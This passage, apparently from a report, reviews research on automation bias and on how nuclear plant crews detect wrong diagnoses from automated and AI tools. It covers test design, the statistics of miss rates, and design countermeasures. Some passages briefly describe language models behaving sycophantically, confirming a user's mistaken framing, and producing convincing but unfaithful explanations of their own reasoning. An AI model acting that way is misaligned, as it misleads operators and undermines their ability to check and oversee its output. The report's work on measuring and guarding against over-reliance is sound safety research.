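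People also assume that anyone who can do a hard task can do an easier one. An engineer who can carry out a complicated stress calculation can be trusted to copy a valve number correctly, but the same inference is unsafe with language models. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the abilities of leading systems as "jagged", meaning that they excel at some difficult tasks while failing at others that seem simpler. After a model has answered a hard question about heat transfer well, its user is likely to check the valve number less carefully, and an error there could send a technician to the wrong equipment.

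Language models also tend to agree with the person asking, which researchers call sycophancy. This is partly because developers train the models on people's ratings of their answers, and people often prefer answers that support their own view. Suppose a technician asks whether a low water reading is "just that transmitter again". The program may well answer yes and list four earlier transmitter failures, all real. If the technician had asked about a leak instead, the same program might have listed earlier leaks. Stein warns of a related effect, in which people search less widely for other explanations once an AI has framed the issue. In this example, the technician framed the issue and the AI added evidence to support that framing.

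In the cockpit experiments, the error started with the machine, so a user who checked the gauges had a chance to notice the mismatch. With a chat program that tends to agree with its user, the program's answer matches the user's first guess from the start. A second engineer who asks the same program about the same suspicion will probably get the same support, and the condition report will then have two signatures for a diagnosis that neither engineer checked against another gauge.

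## Testing whether operators notice failing automation

A plant can measure how often its staff accept wrong answers from automation by deliberately giving them some where no harm can follow, such as in the training simulator for control room crews. *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, by Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, shows why such tests matter: much of the NRC's guidance on control room design rests on data from fields such as aviation and defence, and only a little on experiments in a nuclear setting.

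### Running a test

Suppose a plant wants to introduce a program that diagnoses faults from sensor data. The test team first chooses an error that would matter. For example, the water level falls because a pipe is leaking, but the program diagnoses a faulty transmitter. The simulator must also show the crew evidence of the leak, such as a falling reading on a second level gauge and rising humidity in the containment building, so that they have a way to detect the error.

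The crew then learns to use the program and is told truthfully how reliable it is. They work through several events that the program diagnoses correctly. The leak comes next, and the program displays the wrong diagnosis exactly as it displayed the correct ones. The simulator records what the crew does.

The test also needs other crews to face the same leak without the program. If three crews in ten mistake the leak for a transmitter fault both with and without the program, the program has not made that mistake more common.

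The main result is the detection rate, the share of crews that reject the wrong diagnosis. The team has to define rejection before the test starts. For example, a crew that opens the procedure for a leak has rejected the diagnosis, but an operator who says the reading looks odd and then carries on has not. The team should also count how often crews reject correct diagnoses, because a crew that distrusted every diagnosis would have a perfect detection rate but get no benefit from the program.

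Detection time starts when evidence contradicting the automation appears. The plant's safety analysis sets the deadline. If it assumes the crew will isolate a leak within 20 minutes, a crew that takes 25 minutes to recognize that the automation's diagnosis is wrong has failed. Average detection times can mislead because they leave out crews that never notice. If six of ten crews notice after about four minutes and the other four never do, the average is still about four minutes.

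Eye-tracking cameras help explain why an operator missed an automation failure. A control room may have more than 8,000 displays and controls, and the recording shows whether the operator looked at the gauge that contradicted the program. Moving the gauge next to the program's output might help an operator who never looked at it, but would do little for one who looked at it for three seconds and still believed the program.

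Researchers usually measure workload too, since it affects how much people check the automation. The most common tool is the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which participants rate mental demand, time pressure, effort and three other aspects of a task from 0 to 100. Researchers can also give participants a minor extra task, such as acknowledging gauges that drop below a limit. If participants get slower at it, the main task is probably taking more of their attention. Crews may detect a smaller share of failures in a real emergency than in a quiet simulator test with one fault at a time.

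### Why the first failure counts most

Until the program first fails, the crew has seen it give only correct answers. Once they have caught an error, or an instructor has told them about one they missed, they check more carefully. Only the first failure therefore shows how they behave after a long run of good advice. At a real plant, most failures of a reliable tool will come after such a run.

Averaging over several failures hides how often crews miss the first one. Suppose 20 crews each receive four wrong diagnoses. Ten crews miss the first, and two miss each of the next three. The average miss rate is 20% (16 of 80), although half the crews miss the first wrong diagnosis.

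A crew's first automation failure is hard to study because each crew can experience it only once. If a second failure follows an hour later, the crew is already suspicious. Researchers who need more data are therefore tempted to include several failures per person and to warn participants beforehand that the automation makes mistakes, but both choices make the test less like an ordinary night shift.

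A simulator can't fully reproduce the months of reliable automation that precede a failure at a plant. Operators also expect something to go wrong in a simulator, because they use it to practice handling faults. Crews will therefore probably catch more errors in the test than they would at work, so a poor result tells us more about their performance at the plant than a good one does.

### Student volunteers at the NRC's test facility

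Watkins and colleagues studied two degrees of automation on a simulated pressurised water reactor at the NRC's Human Performance Test Facility. The participants were University of Central Florida students with no experience of operating a plant. Each played a reactor operator, while two researchers played the rest of the crew from a script. The participants followed a computer-based procedure (on-screen instructions) adapted from the emergency procedure for a total loss of alternating-current power.

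In one experiment, 45 students worked through two versions of the procedure, each with 25 steps. In most steps, they found an instrument or control and checked its state. In four steps they watched a gauge for a change, and in four they operated a control. The automation gave its own assessment at every step. Under *management by consent*, the student had to approve or override it. Under *management by exception*, the automation went ahead unless the student overrode it within a set time. These are the third and fourth of five levels of automation in NRC guidance, which run from manual to autonomous operation.

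The automation was wrong in two of the 25 steps, and the students knew that it was reliable but not perfect. They responded faster under management by exception, averaging 7.3 seconds compared with 8.8. They also felt more time pressure, rating it 28 out of 100 compared with 19, although their overall workload ratings did not differ significantly. Watkins and colleagues had expected the higher degree of automation to reduce workload. They suggest that keeping track of the time left for an override was itself demanding.

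The response times are of limited use for judging safety. A student who compares the automation's answer with the instrument takes longer than one who accepts it without checking, so faster responses could reflect either an easier task or less checking. The experiment measured performance by response time, which cannot show how often students caught the two wrong answers.

A second experiment, with 31 students, did measure accuracy. It used management by consent throughout and added 20 steps in which students approved or rejected a suggested rate for changing the reactor's power. The automation was wrong in six of the 45 steps. The researchers varied the workload by having the automation highlight either the exact instrument the student needed or a larger area containing it.

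Students were right in 97% of the power-change steps but only 83% of the steps that required watching a gauge for five minutes. They caught 58% of the gauge drops in the extra monitoring task. These results support the old finding that people are poor at waiting for a rare signal. The results don't directly show how well the students caught the automation's errors, because the accuracy scores count both accepting a correct answer and rejecting a wrong one.

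An average accuracy above 90% on the checking steps could mean that students caught all of the automation's errors or missed more than half of them. The automation gave wrong answers on two of the 17 steps, so a student who approved everything would score 88%. Students averaged 95.7% in the easier condition, or 0.72 mistakes each. They missed 36% of the automation's errors if all their mistakes were acceptances of wrong answers, and none if all were rejections of correct ones. In the harder condition, where the average was 93.1%, they could have missed anywhere from none to 59%.

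The experiment's measure of "automation dependence" has a related flaw. Watkins and colleagues define it as the percentage of steps in which participants followed the automation's recommendation, but for checking and power-change steps they calculate it as the percentage of correct actions. A student who caught both wrong answers in the checking steps would therefore score 100% for dependence, while one who blindly approved everything would score 88%. The researchers also count accepting a wrong answer as a "false alarm" and rejecting a correct one as a "miss", which is probably the reverse of what a plant engineer would expect.

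The dependence measure makes more sense for the gauge-watching steps. It records how often students responded correctly through the automated procedure instead of acting directly on the panel. This share rose from 41% with exact highlighting to 52% with vague highlighting, so students relied more on the automated route when finding the instrument took more effort. The increase fits the attentional explanation of automation bias, although it doesn't show that students made more errors as a result.

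*Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant Operation* (Schreck and colleagues, 2025) is almost certainly a second report of the first experiment rather than independent confirmation of it. The workload ratings and trust correlations are almost identical, down to the second or third decimal place. The two accounts differ on some points. Schreck and colleagues list the participants as working individually, not in a crew of three. They also report that students acknowledged the extra gauges significantly faster under management by exception (10.1 seconds instead of 12.5), whereas Watkins and colleagues found no significant difference.

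Schreck and colleagues also compare their results with an earlier NRC experiment that used a similar emergency procedure without automation. Its participants rated their overall workload at 31 out of 100, compared with 22 for those who had automation under management by consent. Automation may well have caused some of that difference, but the students in the earlier experiment also worked in crews of three and did their tasks in a different order.

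Results from students may not fully apply to operators. Earlier work at the facility found that novices and former operators reported similar workload on simple tasks after researchers reduced the number of controls on the novices' panels. Watkins and colleagues have not made the same comparison for trust, and noticing a false diagnosis depends much more on knowledge of the plant than finding a switch does. Their simulator also leaves out the reactor's physics so that every participant has the same experience. At a real plant, a valve that is open when the automation reports it shut will affect flows, temperatures and levels elsewhere, and an experienced operator may notice one of those effects.

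### Licensed operators at Halden, and the trouble with trust

The Halden Reactor Project, a long-running international research programme in Norway, is the NRC's main source of controlled experiments with licensed operators. Its simulator studies are relatively close to real work because the participants know how a plant behaves and can disagree with the automation for technical reasons.

A trial that only asks operators whether they trust a tool can miss problems with their performance. In 2010, Skraaning, Eitrheim and Lau compared two control room interfaces, one of which showed operators more of what the automation was doing. According to Watkins and colleagues, operators using that interface understood the situation better and trusted the automation more, but their overall performance did not improve and they became worse at detecting disturbances in the plant. The extra information may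 have drawn their attention away from the plant itself.

Other work from Halden gives further reasons for caution. Skjerve and Skraaning raised concerns in 2004 about how reliably operators can judge whether an automated system deserves trust. In a 1999 study by Tasset and colleagues, trust in the automation was higher when its efficiency was lower. Nystad, Kaarstad and McDonald found in 2019 that operators under high workload may misdiagnose a fault because they settle on an unsuitable explanation for an odd instrument reading and do not consider others. A wrong AI diagnosis would supply such an explanation.

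Researchers still like trust questionnaires, which take a few minutes and give every participant a score. The one used in the NRC experiments has 12 items, including how deceptive, reliable and familiar the system is, and totals range from 12 to 84. The students' average was in the mid-50s, which Watkins and colleagues took to mean that they trusted the automation too little, given that it was right about 90% of the time. This inference is weak because no score on the questionnaire corresponds to 90% reliability. Newcomers will also rate their familiarity low however good the system is, which lowers their totals.

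The score partly reflects the person's general attitude to automation. Students who said before the experiment that they tended to trust automated systems gave higher ratings afterwards, with correlations of 0.37 and 0.43 under the two degrees of automation. Ratings were similar whether the automation waited for approval or acted without it, although the students' response times differed clearly.

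*Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) reviewed tests of a US military model for showing users the reasoning of automated agents. Some tests found convincing effects on trust, but the effects on performance were inconsistent, and those on users' awareness of the situation were small or absent.

A test of whether operators notice failing automation needs to record what they looked at and did when the program was wrong. Trust ratings may help explain the result, but they can't replace that record. An operator who says she trusts the program can still check it every time because the procedure requires it, and one who calls himself a sceptic can stop checking at three in the morning.

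None of the nuclear experiments described here gave licensed crews a wrong diagnosis from a modern AI model. The NRC tested students with simple automation that misreported an instrument's state or suggested an unsafe rate of change, and the Halden work cited here studied conventional automation. Neither measured how often a licensed crew would accept a fluent, well-argued but false explanation of why a pump is vibrating.

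### Does more automation make failures worse?

Some human-factors researchers argue that the better automation works on ordinary days, the worse people cope when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. As the degree of automation rises, routine performance improves and workload falls, but people tend to end up out of the loop, meaning they no longer follow what the automated process is doing and are slow to take over.

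The main evidence comes from a 2014 analysis by Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues, which combined the results of 18 experiments. People's performance when automation failed suffered most when the automation moved from supplying and analysing information to choosing what to do. In a nuclear plant, the risk would rise most between a program that collects past reports about a pump and one that tells the crew what is wrong with it and how to respond.

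In 2019, Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning challenged the claim that automation improves routine work but worsens the handling of failures, known as the lumberjack effect. They did not find this trade-off in a realistic simulation of nuclear process control. They concluded that the effect, which researchers had established largely in simple laboratory tasks, may not apply to complex work.

Laboratory results might not apply to control rooms. A laboratory participant often has one screen, one automated function and no other work that depends on understanding the system. A control room crew has several people, written procedures and many separate automatic systems, and must keep track of the plant for other reasons even when one system needs no help. Automating one more function may therefore not cause the crew to lose track of the plant.

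In a published reply, Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues argued that Jamieson and Skraaning had chosen an unsuitable form of automation for the test and had not measured routine performance. The second objection is serious, because a study that doesn't measure the gain in routine performance can't show that the gain has no downside. They also criticised how the study assessed operators' awareness of the situation. They pointed out that the operators' own ratings supported the lumberjack effect, and suggested that the study may have been too small to detect the effect in other measures.

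Sample size is a problem in this field. If a higher degree of automation doubled the share of crews missing a failure from 10% to 20%, a study would need about 200 crews in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase by the usual statistical standards. No simulator programme is likely to recruit that many licensed crews for one comparison. Studies can use fewer crews if they measure something continuous, such as detection time, but a small study that finds "no significant difference" may still have missed a difference that matters.

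Other results support the trade-off but don't settle the dispute. Watkins and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Qing and colleagues, in which automating a nuclear plant's emergency procedures reduced operators' workload compared with paper but also reduced their awareness of the situation. They also cite a 2000 study by Kaber, Onal and Endsley, which involved remotely operated robots rather than reactors. In that study, people lost more awareness after an automation failure if the degree of automation had been higher. The NRC's comparison of consent and exception doesn't help much, since it measured how fast students responded, not how many failures they missed.

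Jamieson and Skraaning make a good case against assuming that a laboratory result will hold in a control room, but their study does not show that crews can take on more automation without losing their ability to handle its failures. A plant that wants to let a program act instead of only advise would therefore have to test its own crews under both arrangements. If the test finds no difference, the plant should also state how large a difference the test could have missed.

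### Do trained professionals do better?

Many of the most alarming results come from students or from people doing unfamiliar tasks for small payments. Licensed operators have years of training, know their equipment and have strong reasons to avoid mistakes. Two recent publications suggest that these advantages matter.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from what they believed was either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the right answer for themselves, cadets switched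 to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, and the public in 9.0%.

Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When the researchers counted only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age, sex and attitudes to AI, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. Training may have contributed to the difference, since all cadets study decision-making and the use of AI. But the cadets were also much better at the task, identifying 77% of the practice aircraft correctly compared with 52% for the public. With two possible answers, 52% is close to guessing, and someone who is guessing has little reason to resist advice. The researchers also adjusted for practice scores, but five practice images measure skill only roughly.

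The dates further complicate the comparison, because the public took part in 2022, before ChatGPT had made many people familiar with AI errors, and the cadets took part in 2025. The cadets were also less willing to change their answers, whether the advice came from an AI or a person. The task tested only commission errors, not omission errors.

Cadets switched their answers in 8.5% of trials when the adviser had supposedly been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when it was supposedly still being tested. Kahn and colleagues regard this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But both descriptions came with a mixture of right and wrong advice, so the claim of extensive testing did not identify better advice. A vendor's statement that its product is "extensively tested" could make careful people rely on it more, whether or not the tests covered the plant's own faults.

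In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) tried to explain why some studies of AI advice find automation bias and others don't. They counted nine studies that found it and four that didn't. In all four that didn't, specialists did tasks that matched their work. Most of the studies that found bias used either online workers with no stake in the result or specialists doing something outside their normal job. When specialists did show bias on familiar work, the evidence for it was much weaker.

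Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that people without a reason to care put in the minimum effort, which makes sense for online workers paid by the task. However, the groups into which they divide the nine studies add up to ten, and their list of nine includes one study twice. Specialists are also hard to recruit, so studies of them may be too small to reliably detect a real effect. The thirteen experiments suggest that expertise helps, but there are too few to measure by how much.

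Expertise does not protect people completely, however. The pathologists and airline pilots in the previous section followed wrong automated advice on tasks from their own fields.

A licensed crew handling a routine pump fault works under the favourable conditions that Ziadeh and Knoche describe, because they are experts doing a familiar task that matters to them. In a rare accident, the same crew may be seeing a combination of symptoms for the first time outside a simulator. They then have less experience to check the program's diagnosis against, just when a wrong diagnosis could do the most harm. A test that uses only common faults would probably overstate how well the crew will notice the program's errors in a rare accident.

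### How many crews a test needs

Suppose 20 crews are each shown one wrong diagnosis, and all catch it. The observed miss rate is zero, but the true rate could be well above zero, because crews who sometimes miss such errors could all have caught theirs by chance.

If each crew has a probability *p* of missing the failure, and the crews are independent, the chance that none of the 20 misses it is:

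(1 − p)²⁰

The usual 95% limit is the miss rate *p* at which the chance of a perfect score from 20 crews falls to 5%. A perfect score would be even less likely at higher miss rates, so the test can reasonably rule them out. Solving (1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139. A perfect score is therefore compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 14%, or one crew in seven. Dividing three by the number of crews gives a quick approximation, in this case 15%.

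The same formula shows what other tests could establish:

| Crews tested, none missing the failure | Highest miss rate still compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Many US plants have six crews. If such a plant tested all six and every crew noticed the automation failing, it still could not rule out that similar crews would miss such a failure more than a third of the time. Supporting a claim that crews miss it no more than 1% of the time would require testing every crew at about 50 plants of that size without a miss. In a test of 20 crews, a single miss raises the upper limit on the miss rate from 14% to about 22%.

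If 20 crews each receive five wrong diagnoses, the 100 responses are not independent, because a crew that catches one error becomes more alert to the next and a crew with poor habits may miss several. Counting each operator separately has the same problem, because people in one control room influence one another. Trials of reduced crews have the same limits.

A limit of 14% is still useful. If the program misdiagnoses one event in a hundred, and crews miss at most 14% of those errors, then undetected errors occur in at most about 0.14% of events. Whether that is low enough depends on how often such events occur and what happens when the crew gets one wrong. The calculation applies only to the kind of failure tested. A test in which all twenty crews noticed that the program had misread a leak provides no evidence about whether they would notice a misdiagnosed pump.

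Plants could collect more evidence over time by putting an unannounced AI failure into the simulator sessions that crews already attend for retraining. Plants using the same AI program could combine their results if they used the same scenario and the same definition of a miss. They would have to keep the scenario secret until the last crew had finished, which is difficult when crews meet at shift handover every twelve hours. The supplier would also have to avoid updating the program until then, because if an update changed how it fails, plants would have to start collecting results again.

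## Designing tools and procedures so that errors are noticed

When tests show that crews accept too many wrong answers, a plant can change the tool, the procedure around it or the training. Making people distrust the tool is not enough, because they would also lose its help. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) reports an experiment in which 32 graduate students, with backgrounds similar to those of new operators, made fewer wrong decisions with less mental effort when a program helped them find the right procedure for an abnormal event. Researchers therefore measure *appropriate reliance*, which is how often people follow correct advice and override wrong advice.

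Many countermeasures reduce over-reliance on AI (following wrong advice) without helping people judge when to follow it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a trial in which 400 participants solved logic problems and estimated numbers from images with AI advice. The researchers tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of words with high model uncertainty, and advice that only implied the answer. Each reduced over-reliance in at least some versions of the test, but they generally failed to improve appropriate reliance. In some conditions, participants became more confident after relying on the AI inappropriately.

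### Deciding before the program answers

To avoid anchoring on the program's answer, an engineer can record her own first. When she opens a condition report, she sees only the description and the equipment's history. After she enters her classification, the program displays its own, and she has to resolve any difference. Researchers call such steps *cognitive forcing*. In other versions, the program delays its answer or gives it only on request.

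*To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance significantly more than simple explanations of the AI's advice did. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of measures and remedies, also reports positive effects from cognitive forcing and deliberation. It lists displays of the AI's uncertainty and several common kinds of explanation under "No Effect".

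*Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), apparently recounting the same 2021 experiment, notes that participants disliked being forced to think and gave the lowest ratings to the forms of forcing that worked best. A plant that chose a design by asking staff which they preferred could easily discard the safest one. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited the most.

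Forcing engineers to classify reports before seeing the program's answer also takes time. If an engineer needs 15 minutes to classify a report by hand, the program saves her no time. A plant would probably reserve this step for reports about safety equipment. It should use a fixed equipment list to select those reports, because a program could leave out the ones it had misclassified.

Entering a first judgement can also become a habit. According to the NRC's *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (NUREG-0700), verification steps can lose their effect if users perform them unconsciously as part of the action. An engineer who types "routine" before reading each report has not made an independent judgement. The plant can check the program's log for this, and a first judgement entered after only three seconds would be a warning sign.

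### Showing evidence and giving explanations

A tool can show the evidence behind its answer, such as the source passage or the sensor trend, or explain the answer in words, and the two have different effects. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* also describes a large experiment in which explanations alone made people rely more on language models' answers, whether correct or incorrect. People over-relied less when answers cited sources or when they could see inconsistencies in a wrong explanation. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), which probably summarises the same experiment, says that clickable sources encouraged people to accept correct suggestions and discouraged them from accepting wrong ones.

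Sources take time to read, and they cannot show that the search missed a relevant report. They may also lead users to stop investigating too early. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites a finding that explanations and sources can make users less willing to ask follow-up questions.

Explanations can appear to improve people's use of AI advice when they only make people follow it more often. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received advice from an AI that drew on more than one kind of data. Appropriate reliance was 61.8% with the overall advice alone, 63.9% with an added explanation, and 66.9% with an explanation plus separate advice for each kind of data. It rose because participants followed the AI more often, which raises appropriate reliance whenever the AI is usually right. They had not become better at telling right advice from wrong. Across the experiment, they overrode correct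 advice in 20.8% of trials and wrong advice in 9.7%.

An explanation can even draw attention away from the evidence. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked people's eye movements as they considered an AI's changes to a shift plan. They liked the explanations and looked at them, but spent less time looking at the plan. They accepted about as many suggestions as before. The researchers concluded that people had used the explanations for reassurance instead of evaluating them. In a control room, the equivalent would be an operator who reads the program's reasoning instead of the gauges.

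The explanation may also be wrong. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reports that an incorrect explanation can leave people with a coherent understanding of the wrong feature. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) found well-formed but false accounts when language models explained another program's decisions. The researchers assumed that such accounts would mislead operators but did not test this.

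*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) offers some support for that assumption. When the AI contradicted participants and was wrong, those without AI experience switched to its answer in 73.3% of cases if it gave a text explanation, compared with 36.9% for those with AI experience. When the explanation was a bar chart, however, those with experience switched to the wrong answer in 59.0% of cases. The researchers reported these figures descriptively but left them out of their statistical model, so the differences may not hold up elsewhere.

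Explanations can help when people are required to engage with them, have an outside reason to do so, or find doing so easier than the task itself, according to earlier experiments cited in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026). A technician can check a valve number against one line of a drawing in seconds, but checking an explanation of why a pump vibrates may take as much expertise as diagnosing the pump.

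Separate lines of evidence also help people notice errors, because they can visibly disagree. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites work in which people questioned the AI more when its visual and written explanations conflicted, but were doubly misled when both were wrong. The same work found that causal explanations helped people recognise an unreliable AI.

Licensed operators may find raw data more useful than explanations of single recommendations. Ziadeh and Knoche report that experts in a field rely less on such explanations, since they can judge the data directly, and care more about how the model works overall. But studies disagree on whether describing the model's training data and known biases reduces automation bias, and too much information can overwhelm people.

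### Showing uncertainty

A tool can display how certain each answer is so that staff can focus on checking the doubtful ones. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), roughly 200 participants judged claims with an AI's help and followed it more when its stated certainty was high. However, explaining the uncertainty made no difference to over-reliance compared with other explanations.

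Whether the display improves safety depends on how well the program's certainty ratings match its accuracy. Suppose a program makes 1,000 diagnoses, of which 20 are wrong, and marks 100 as uncertain, including 12 of the wrong ones. Engineers who study those 100 carefully can catch the 12. The other eight errors are among the 900 diagnoses marked as certain, which the engineers now have a reason to check less. Errors caused by a built-in bias will often be in that group, because a program that has learned a wrong answer from many examples can rate that answer as highly certain.

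The form of the message also matters. *Is That Clear?* cites work showing that people rely less on a language model that expresses doubt in the first person. Yamani and colleagues were testing colour codes that show the confidence of a language model's answers in nuclear work, and were tracking users' eye movements, but they had no results to report in 2025.

### How much of the automation operators should see

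Skraaning and colleagues, researchers at Halden and Idaho, point out that engineers use "transparency" in two opposite senses. *Seeing-into* transparency shows operators the automation's goals, inputs and actions, while *seeing-through* transparency hides the automation so well that operators seem to be working directly on the task.

Skraaning and colleagues use the Boeing 737 MAX to show how hidden automation can fail. The aircraft's larger engines made its nose more likely to rise too steeply, so Boeing added software that pushed the nose down automatically. The pilots' manual did not mention the software. In two fatal accidents, a faulty sensor made the software respond as if the aircraft were climbing too steeply, and the pilots struggled to counter a system they did not know about. Hiding automation is sometimes sensible, however. Electronic stability control in cars works silently and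 saves thousands of lives a year, and few drivers would benefit from a display explaining its actions.

NUREG-0700 describes an automatic controller that keeps the level in a leaking tank normal by pumping in more water. Operators who watch only the level may not know about the leak. When the pump can no longer keep up, they have to work out quickly whether the controller or the tank has failed. A display that shows the pump's flow beside the tank level would reveal the problem earlier.

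The experiments support this kind of display for simple automation. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found that transparency brought the expected benefits when automation controlled individual components. These benefits did not appear in their third experiment, where automation carried out procedures. They advise developers not to assume that the principle extends to software agents. A likely reason for the difference is that a valve controller has only a few states to show, while an agent working through a procedure has a plan, a history and many inputs, and following all of these takes the operator's attention away from the plant.

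Other studies also found that transparency can add to workload. Bond compared low, medium and high transparency in a simulated fishing task. Performance and situational awareness did not change, but workload rose until participants felt overwhelmed. USAARL, a US Army research laboratory, found that transparency affected workload but did not significantly raise trust. Letting people choose when to hand over control did more to match their trust to the automation's reliability. Their situational awareness was best when they had this choice and the display showed less information.

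Skraaning and colleagues propose an intermediate goal for opaque AI that they call *attainable comprehension*, in which operators get a simplified rationale for what the program does without fully understanding how it works. They found no established method for designing this. The experiments on explanations suggest a risk that a simple rationale will reassure people without helping them find errors.

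Showing operators the automation's limits may be more useful than showing them its reasoning. NUREG-0700 suggests a color code that is green under the conditions the automation was built for, yellow when conditions start to depart from them, and red when operators can no longer rely on it. *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors* (Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues, 2025) examines what can go wrong when control passes between an AI and a person. The person should take over at set limits, such as the loss of a safety margin, but may not be watching for them, may have a display that shows them poorly, or may take over without knowing the plant's current state. The paper cites a 2010 incident without AI at Arkansas Nuclear One, where an incomplete transfer of control rods from automatic to manual control caused power to rise rapidly within about 40 seconds.

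### Planting known errors

A plant can find out whether reviewers are still checking by slipping deliberate errors into the work they review. Airports do this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage. At a plant, a supervisor might change the program's classification on a few condition reports and keep a list of the changes.

Suppose she plants 50 errors over several months and the reviewers catch 35, or 70%. In the same period, they find 14 real errors. If real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, there were about 20 real errors (14 ÷ 0.7), and the reviewers missed about six. But with only 50 planted errors, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 82%.

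Planting errors for reviewers to find lets managers measure vigilance continuously, unlike occasional simulator tests. It may also increase vigilance, because reviewers find errors more often and have a reason to keep looking. There seems to be no published trial of the method with AI tools in nuclear work, so the size of that benefit is unknown.

The supervisor can plant only errors she has thought of, so reviewers could catch all of them and still miss a built-in bias that nobody suspects every time. Reviewers may also learn to recognise her errors if she makes them too crude. She must remove every planted error before anyone acts on the report, and she should keep the method out of the live control room, where a false diagnosis could lead to a wrong action.

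### A second person who has not seen the answer

Adding a second reviewer does little to catch errors if both people start from the program's output. The pairs in Skitka's experiment, who shared a screen, made as many errors as people working alone. Stein adds that in a long chain of reviewers, each may assume that somebody else has checked the AI.

To verify a program's conclusion independently, the second person must work from the original evidence and record a conclusion before seeing the program's. Software can enforce this by keeping both answers in a holding file until both are complete. NUREG-0700 recommends considering a similar holding step when wrong inputs could seriously affect safety.

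Suppose the program is wrong in 2% of cases and the second person in 5%, for unrelated reasons. Both will be wrong in 0.1% of cases and exactly one in 6.8%, so with 40 reports a day, somebody has to resolve nearly three disagreements daily. The person will be wrong in almost three-quarters of those disagreements. After a few months, reviewers may start accepting the program's answer by default, and whoever resolves the disagreements would need to go back to the evidence each time.

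The method requires a second full judgement, which removes most of the labour saving for the items it covers. It also fails if both parties depend on the same faulty sensor. The evidence for it is indirect and comes mainly from the experiments on deciding first.

### Accountability and practice with failures

Pilots who felt personally accountable for how they used automation made fewer errors, but Mosier and colleagues could not create that feeling by imposing accountability. Stein concludes from this that following a procedure does not give the same protection as a sense of responsibility. Adding a signature box to an AI-drafted work package therefore probably achieves little.

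Real consequences for accuracy may do more to stop people from answering when they are unsure. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which people could decline to answer a question. When they had access to AI advice, which was usually wrong, they almost stopped declining. With no money at stake, people with the AI answered more questions than people without it but got fewer right. Paying for accuracy partly restored their willingness to decline.

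A plant can make one named person responsible for each decision, give that person time to check, and tell them afterward what the fault turned out to be. It should not pay operators per correct diagnosis. Its forms should accept "cannot determine yet" as an answer. Accountability that turns into blame would discourage condition reports, which depend on people admitting mistakes.

Warning people that the AI makes mistakes changes what they know more readily than what they do. Stein reports that aviation training works better when crews experience deliberate automation failures, although such training does not eliminate automation bias. He also describes two incidents in the 2003 Iraq war in which operators of US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people, after the system wrongly classified the aircraft as threats. A later analysis blamed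 the shootdowns on unwarranted trust in the classification and on training that put too little emphasis on verifying it independently.

The simulated tool failures used to test a plant's crews can also train them, though this takes simulator time and requires instructors to know how the tool fails in practice. If the tool fails in every session, crews will learn to distrust it only in the simulator, so it should give correct advice in most sessions. The lesson will probably fade during months of reliable service, and instructors would have to repeat it.

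### What the NRC asks of a designer

The NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711) describes how the agency's staff should review an applicant's process for designing around people. Its twelve elements include learning from operating experience, analysing tasks, designing displays, testing the finished system and monitoring performance afterwards. The review works from the top down. A designer starts with a safety goal, such as keeping the core cooled, and identifies the functions it requires. The designer then assigns each function to people or machines, breaks it into tasks, and works out which displays, controls, procedures and training each task needs.

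For a diagnosis aid, this means establishing what the operator must decide, and from what evidence, before designing any screens. It also means testing the aid together with crews, plant displays and procedures, rather than only measuring the program's accuracy.

NUREG-0700 gives detailed criteria for reviewing designs. The display should show an automated system's goals, progress and inputs, and the quality of those inputs. Users should be able to ask for the basis of a recommendation and, in most cases, stop the automation and take over. A system that supports operators' decisions should show how certain its advice is and why, and alert them when a problem is beyond its capabilities. The criteria are not legal requirements, so NRC staff can accept a design that departs from them.

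Much of this suits AI tools, and the criteria on inputs and limits would have helped in several of the failures above. But the NRC lists no revision after the third, from July 2020, before chat programs were in general use. The criteria for operator support systems come almost entirely from a document from 1994, when such programs applied rules that engineers had written. The NRC wants the program to list each rule it used and link it to a conclusion. A neural network has no such list, and a language model asked for one can write a convincing list that had nothing to do with how it reached its answer.

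The criteria on limits have a similar gap. A conventional program can warn operators when a pressure reading is outside the range its formula covers, but a question in ordinary language has no such range, and a chat program may not detect that a question is beyond its abilities. NUREG-0700 suggests a certainty scale from −1 to +1, but its automation criteria do not explain how to test whether a language model's stated certainty matches its error rate. They also do not cover a model that changes after crews have tested it, and they contain no guidance for fully automatic systems.

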